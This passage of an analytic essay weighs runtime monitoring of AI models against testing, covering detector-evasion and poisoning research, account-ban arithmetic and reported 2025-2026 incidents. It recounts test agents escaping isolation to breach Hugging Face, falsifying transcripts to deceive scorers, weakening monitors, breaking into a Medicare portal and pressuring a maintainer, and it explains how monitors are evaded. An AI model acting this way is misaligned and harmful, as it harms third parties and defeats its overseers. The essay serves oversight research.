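Nobody can write down A or M for a language model, so no program can prove that the two sets don't overlap. They still help explain why the choice of detector matters. An anomaly detector defines A by what is usual, without reference to M. A harm classifier tries to recognise the members of M, so an attack can't evade it just by looking ordinary.

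*Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (Fogla and Lee, 2006) examines detectors that record how often each byte, or each pair of bytes, appears in normal traffic. An attacker can disguise an attack so that its frequencies match. The paper proves that finding the best possible match is NP-complete, which means that no known efficient method works in every case. However, an attacker only needs a match good enough to stay under the detection threshold, and finding one took a few seconds for single bytes and several minutes for pairs. Evading the detector that used pairs also required spreading the attack over more packets, so the extra detail made evasion harder but did not prevent it.

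Fogla and Lee suggested using disguised attacks to improve the detector. The operator generates many such attacks and looks for measurements on which the attacks seem normal but real traffic seems odd. Ignoring those measurements lowers the scores of normal traffic more than the scores of attacks, so the operator can lower the threshold with few extra false alarms. Fogla and Lee had not yet tested the idea in detail.

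### Retraining a detector by degrees

Detectors that keep learning have another weakness, because an attacker can gradually teach them to accept abuse. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that keeps the average c of n past items and raises an alarm when a new item x lies further than r from c. In one version, each accepted item updates the average:

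c′ = c + (x − c)/n.

If a detector's centre is the average of n past items, an attacker can move it towards a planned attack by repeatedly sending items just inside the boundary on that side. Each item moves the centre by r/n, where r is the distance from the centre to the boundary. If n stays at 1,000, moving the centre by 5r takes 5,000 items. If the detector keeps every item, n grows and each new item moves the centre less, so the same shift takes about 1,000 × (e⁵ − 1), or 147,000 items. But keeping every item also makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate changes in use.

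Kloft and Laskov found that limiting the attacker's share of the traffic protects better, because honest items keep pulling the centre back. If the attacker sends a share ν of all items, the honest items' pull balances the attacker's on average when the centre has moved by r × ν/(1 − ν). With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move the centre by only about 0.05r, however long the attack lasts.

Practical attacks needed little added traffic. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested a detector of unusual traffic volumes with data from a large research network. Adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links for a week raised the share of attacks the detector missed from 4% to 24%. Attackers who added about 5% a week for three weeks had a 50% chance of evading it. The team later described a defence in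 *Antidote* (2009).

A harm classifier trained on written rules is less exposed to this, because users' messages don't automatically become training data. A profile of normal use that the developer refreshes from live traffic is more exposed, and so is a guard that stores its own verdicts, like the one Leng and colleagues built.

### Do attackers take the trouble?

In response to this research, Sommer and Paxson argued that studying a particular detector takes time and skill, and that most attackers try the same attack on many targets and move on when it fails. In the prompt logs that Talos collected, most attackers relied on simple lies, which fits this description.

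However, indiscriminate attackers can copy the work of skilled ones. The attack script that Wagner and Soto picked more or less at random included steps to escape a common restriction, whether or not the target used it. They expected script writers to add ways past popular detectors too. Published jailbreaks can spread the same way. Sommer and Paxson's reply is also weaker for the gravest harms, because a few determined attackers matter more there than thousands of careless ones.

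Adaptive attackers have defeated most of the published language-model defences that researchers have seriously tried to break. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all 12 defences they studied, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although the original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The researchers assumed that attackers had ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so it is still unclear how much effort and computing power a real attacker would need.

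### What is proved about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a developer cannot always build an efficient filter for a model's prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

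The proof assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals while in use. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a large, known amount of computation. Finally, it assumes that the filter runs faster than the model, so the model has time to do computations that the filter does not. Ball and colleagues defend this last assumption by pointing out that a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and would itself need checking.

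The theorem concerns a model constructed for the proof. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived flaws sometimes turn out to matter. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, through a kind of flaw that had once seemed theoretical. Their argument is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop everything, but it doesn't show that any current model behaves like the one in the proof. The theorem doesn't apply to probes, because they read the model's internals.

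A second theorem covers output filters, including some that run for longer than the model, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Working instructions for a nerve agent are much closer to that case. Red-teamers would also have trouble with answers like the business plan, since they too have to decide whether an answer is harmful.

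### Making evasion expensive

A monitor that attackers can evade in principle may still stop most of them if each attempt takes enough effort or money. Developers can make attempts more demanding in several ways.

Developers can keep the threshold secret, but security researchers put little trust in secrecy. Wagner and Soto expected the code of any popular detector to leak, and Fogla and Lee noted that attackers can roughly guess a threshold from the false-positive rate an operator would want. In *Towards a Science of Anomaly Detection System Evasion* (2015), Ali, Ashfaq and colleagues blame evasion on the "flawed assumption" that attackers know nothing about the detector. Secrecy protects least when attackers can download the monitor and practise on a private copy. If the monitor runs only on the developer's computers, attackers have to practise where the developer can watch them.

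Every visible block gives the attacker information. Ten attempts, each either blocked or not, are enough to distinguish 1,024 possible thresholds. An attacker who knows whether the model or the monitor stopped an attempt can also defeat them one at a time. Silent flags withhold this information because the monitor records the exchange without visibly reacting. But the user still gets the model's response, so silent flags are suitable only when an attacker needs many responses to do serious damage.

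Frequent classifier updates shorten the useful life of a jailbreak. An attacker who spends 100 hours finding one gets much less use from it if the developer replaces the classifier a week later. But an update can also open new gaps, as Tehabsim and colleagues found.

Disguise can also reduce what the attacker gets. The two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on science questions made the model's answers much worse. Wagner and Soto had to give up the interactive session to get past pH, but they lost little, since an administrator's account is still very valuable. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that disguise will always make an attack much less useful.

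### How long an account survives

Account bans can make repeated attempts expensive. Suppose a monitor catches each try with probability 0.5, the developer closes the account at the first catch, and an attack needs ten tries on the same account. The chance that an account survives all ten is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

An attacker with 1,000 accounts can therefore expect about one success and has a 62% chance of at least one. If each account costs $20, a success costs roughly $20,000 on average.

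The result changes greatly if the developer can link accounts, for example through a shared payment card. Suppose the attacker uses the accounts one after another, and a catch on one immediately closes every account linked to it. The attacker then gets only one real chance per group:

| Accounts in each linked group | Number of groups | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no links) | 1,000 | 62% |
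| 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

If every account is correctly linked to the attacker who controls it, having 1,000 accounts gives an attacker no advantage over having one. Linking can also help limit an attacker's share of the data that a detector learns from, which Kloft and Laskov showed to be useful. But it can also lead to innocent people being punished because they share a card or a network with an attacker.

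These figures are too favorable to the developer for three reasons. The first is that they assume the developer closes an account at the first alarm. No developer could do this, because at the false-alarm rate in the earlier example of strike rules, nearly one innocent user in ten would lose an account every month. If the developer waits for a third alarm, an account stays open through ten tries with probability 56/1,024, or 5.5%, and an attacker with 1,000 unlinked accounts can expect about 55 successes.

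Second, the calculation treats the tries as independent. If half of all disguises always fool the monitor and the other half never do, the monitor still catches half of first tries, but half of the accounts survive all ten. The attacker can then expect 500 successes instead of one.

Third, an attacker may be able to carry lessons from one account to the next. If ten tries spread across accounts are enough to find a working jailbreak, the attacker will lose only about five accounts. Bans therefore do more to stop a long task that must continue in one account than to stop the search for a jailbreak. Linking accounts helps stop that search only if the developer finds the links before the attacker finishes.

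### Opponents who can respond

After release, attackers can practise against a monitor for months, but they can probe the model's own refusals in the same way. A finished test cannot catch this probing, because its result describes the model only as it was on the day the test ended. A developer that relied on testing alone might not notice the attackers until somebody published a jailbreak. Testing does have the advantage that outsiders cannot probe a test that is already over, although the model itself sometimes recognises that it is being tested.

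Probing a monitor usually leaves evidence. In the example without links, an attacker who uses up 1,000 accounts sets off about 999 alarms for one success. The developer could learn from those alarms what the attacker is trying to do, and red-teamers could continue from the most promising failed attempts. The developer loses this advantage if attackers can rehearse on a downloaded copy, because their first attempt on the real service may succeed.

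## Whether detection comes in time

An attacker who gets past a monitor at first may still set it off later. How much a late alarm helps depends on how fast the harm grows and whether anyone can undo it.

### How harm grows

Nobody can take back a recipe for a nerve agent, so a monitor has to stop the answer while the model is still writing it.

A long fraud campaign leaves much more time for detection. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write to its victims and takes $10,000 a day for 100 days. If the developer closes the gang's accounts after ten days, and the gang can't replace the chatbot, people keep $900,000 of the $1 million they would have lost. Banks may recover some of the other $100,000.

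When an agent breaks into a network, the harm comes in jumps. The agent may search for a way in for two days and then copy a database in a minute. The victim can change passwords and rebuild servers, but can't get the copied data back. An intrusion can also spread. If the number of compromised machines doubles every six hours, one machine becomes 16 after a day and 256 after two days.

Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of noticing any of these activities on a given day, independently of other days. It will take ten days on average to notice the fraud, which will then cost about $100,000 instead of $1 million. But an intrusion that needs only three days has a 73% chance (0.9³) of finishing unnoticed. The monitor is useful against the fraud, poor against the intrusion and nearly useless against the recipe.

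Unless the system acts on an alarm automatically, someone has to read it, work out what it means, decide to act, and halt the activity. Each step adds to the delay.

### Intruders in ordinary networks

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes yearly figures on "dwell time", the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. Among the intrusions it investigated in 2024, the median was 11 days, compared with 416 days in 2011.

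Part of that improvement came from criminals who announced themselves to their victims, usually with a ransom demand. The median was 5 days in those cases, 10 days when the victim's own staff found the intruder, and 26 days when another outsider, such as the police, raised the alarm.

Detecting an attack after eleven days is soon enough to limit a slow theft of documents, but probably too late for agents, which can work around the clock and in large numbers.

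### Five cases from 2025 and 2026

| Case | What revealed the problem | Time before discovery | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September 2026 | Alignment tests | Before release | None reported |
| Espionage with Claude, September 2025 | Anthropic's monitoring | Not published | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face's security team, and later OpenAI's | 11 days at OpenAI | Intruders ran code on 41 servers and copied private code |
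| Medicare portal, June 2026 | A review of old runs | Up to 54 days | Intruder read non-public files; no sign of access to patient records |
| UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, July 2026 | UK AISI's own checks | Apparently days | None, according to UK AISI |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the five cases in which testing found the problem before anyone outside the company was exposed to it. OpenAI decided not to release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the tests found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

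Nobody can measure the harm this prevented, because the public never used the model. The result may have been a false alarm, since models that recognise tests sometimes behave worse in them. But a false alarm before release does little harm. In this case customers waited only weeks, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Espionage through ordinary accounts

Anthropic described the espionage case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

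Claude was trained to refuse harmful requests, but the attackers divided the campaign into tasks that each looked harmless, and they said they worked for a legitimate security company. A test of single requests would probably have missed this. Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity lasted so long. It then spent ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts as it identified them and warning the targets.

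Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown. The attackers broke into a few of the targets before they were detected. Some of the other attacks may have failed on their own, since Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Monitoring therefore did not necessarily save all the remaining targets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another.

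OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On July 5, another alarm led staff to discover that agents had taken over an internal software server. They shut the server down, cancelled the agents' credentials and made repairs.

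The tests resumed on July 7. The next day, agents set up a new message board and reached the internet through a different flaw. They compromised parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and informed Hugging Face on July 20.

OpenAI noticed the intrusion too late to help. Hugging Face's staff and their own AI agents had already detected and stopped it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, and Hugging Face had announced it on July 16. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said the FBI also knew before OpenAI did.

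The June alarm came two weeks before the break-in, which was early enough, but staff misjudged what it meant. Agents are supposed to attack things in a hacking test, which may be why staff saw no reason to stop this one. The leaders in charge of incident response also didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. More alarms of the same kind might only have added to alarm fatigue.

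The delay also hurt OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored on the company's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. About 1,200 had taken part by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A person would need seven weeks to read all 70,000 messages and files at one a minute without a break.

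METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The falsified parts were meant to deceive the program that scored the test, but investigators use the same transcripts. A monitor that records events as they happen, somewhere the agents can't access, therefore has an advantage over a later review.

METR's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response. The dates of the missed alarms therefore come from OpenAI.

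OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the case supports runtime monitoring, because the break-in happened where those safeguards were switched off. But OpenAI's staff had already dismissed one alarm, so another monitor would have helped only if they had believed its alarm or if it had stopped the agents automatically.

### The Medicare portal

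On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10, it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

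OpenAI's email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to find the incident, and at least 29 more passed before the email was sent. A better monitor could have shortened only the first period. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports the prime minister's anger at the delay.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, deleted anything or kept its access, so the harm from the agent itself seems to have ended quickly. However, the agent had found a way to give the server commands without a password. Services Australia didn't know about this flaw, so anyone else who found it during those 83 days could have used it too. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

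### Tests that need monitors

UK AISI's case also began as a test, in which the institute gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and ran it 122 times. In 10 runs (about 8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5.

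During cyber testing, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI detected this on July 28. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) dates the testing to the same week, so the delay before detection was probably short. The models ran in configurations that customers can't buy.

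UK AISI replayed the scenario and reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. A developer would want to learn this before release, but the test that led to the finding put a real person at risk.

The obvious precaution of keeping tests offline can fail. Anthropic found four incidents in which it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. As in OpenAI's tests, the usual cyber safeguards were off. A test of dangerous abilities therefore needs a monitor that can stop the model even when the testers believe they have isolated it. The monitor can do this without distorting the results if it lets the model attack its assigned target and intervenes only when the model tries to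 access something else.

### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built Control Room, a system to track and stop models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system triggers the stop. On June 27, staff reviewed the evidence and let the test continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference. Even when people make the right decision, the switch may account for little of the delay. If an alarm and a review take 30 minutes, a 35-second halt is about 2% of the total.

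When a frontier research model at OpenAI reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for a human decision, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This is sensible because the trigger is clear and a mistaken pause wastes only some research time. Automatic pauses would be harder to justify if they happened whenever an agent's plan seemed slightly suspicious, particularly if the agent were working for a customer.

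OpenAI's monitors succeeded in September, when they detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated and closed the gap. In July, by contrast, it had resumed testing within two days of discovering that agents had taken over a server.

This kind of monitoring takes a lot of computation. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives a figure far above the 1% or so that Anthropic estimates for its classifiers, though the two systems do different jobs. The Next Web also relays a warning from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, so a monitor that reads it can be misled. Agents have also sometimes weakened the monitoring meant to catch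 them.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also limit the harm that builds up during a delay by letting fewer people use the model at first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Before employees can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors catch unsafe actions. OpenAI then runs more tests and examines the alarms raised during employees' use before it releases the model to the public.

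Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 tasks, and the developer takes a week to notice and stop it. If employees give it 20,000 tasks a day, one or two failures will occur in that week. If the public gives it 20 million tasks a day, there will be about 1,400. A staged release that starts with employees therefore prevents nearly all of the harm, even though the monitor is no faster.

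However, employees' use of a model, like OpenAI's replays of staff tasks, reveals little about jailbreaks. It also can't protect outsiders from a model that escapes during research, as happened at Hugging Face, because the first review would come too late.

### Cases missing from the record

Testing prevented the harm in only one of the five cases, but this is weak evidence of how often testing works. When a red team finds a fault and the developer repairs it, there is usually no incident to report. GPT-6.1 Astra made the news because OpenAI cancelled a release that people were expecting. Most monitoring successes are missing from these cases too, since a classifier that blocks a dangerous answer mid-sentence rarely makes the news.

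Failures that nobody has detected are also missing, which makes detection look faster than it is. If five intrusions last 2, 5, 10, 200 and 400 days and investigators have found only the first three, they will report a median of 5 days, when the median for all five is 10. Mandiant's figures have the same weakness.

Developers also know about some incidents that they don't publish. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. According to EconoTimes, California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that agents escaped their test environments in at least 80 incidents. By mid-October, Fortune had counted 19 cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI had published. The two counts may cover different things, but most of the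 alleged escapes have received much less attention than the break-in at Hugging Face.

The companies that search hardest and publish most may look the worst, because a company that never looked would have nothing to report. After finding its four incidents, Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This method could find only incidents that left signs of internet access, and only if Claude recognised them.

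When METR wrote about OpenAI, it similarly worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. It acknowledges that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that it now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst. If those logs also included the faults testers caught and the attacks monitors blocked, researchers could start to compare how often each method works in time.
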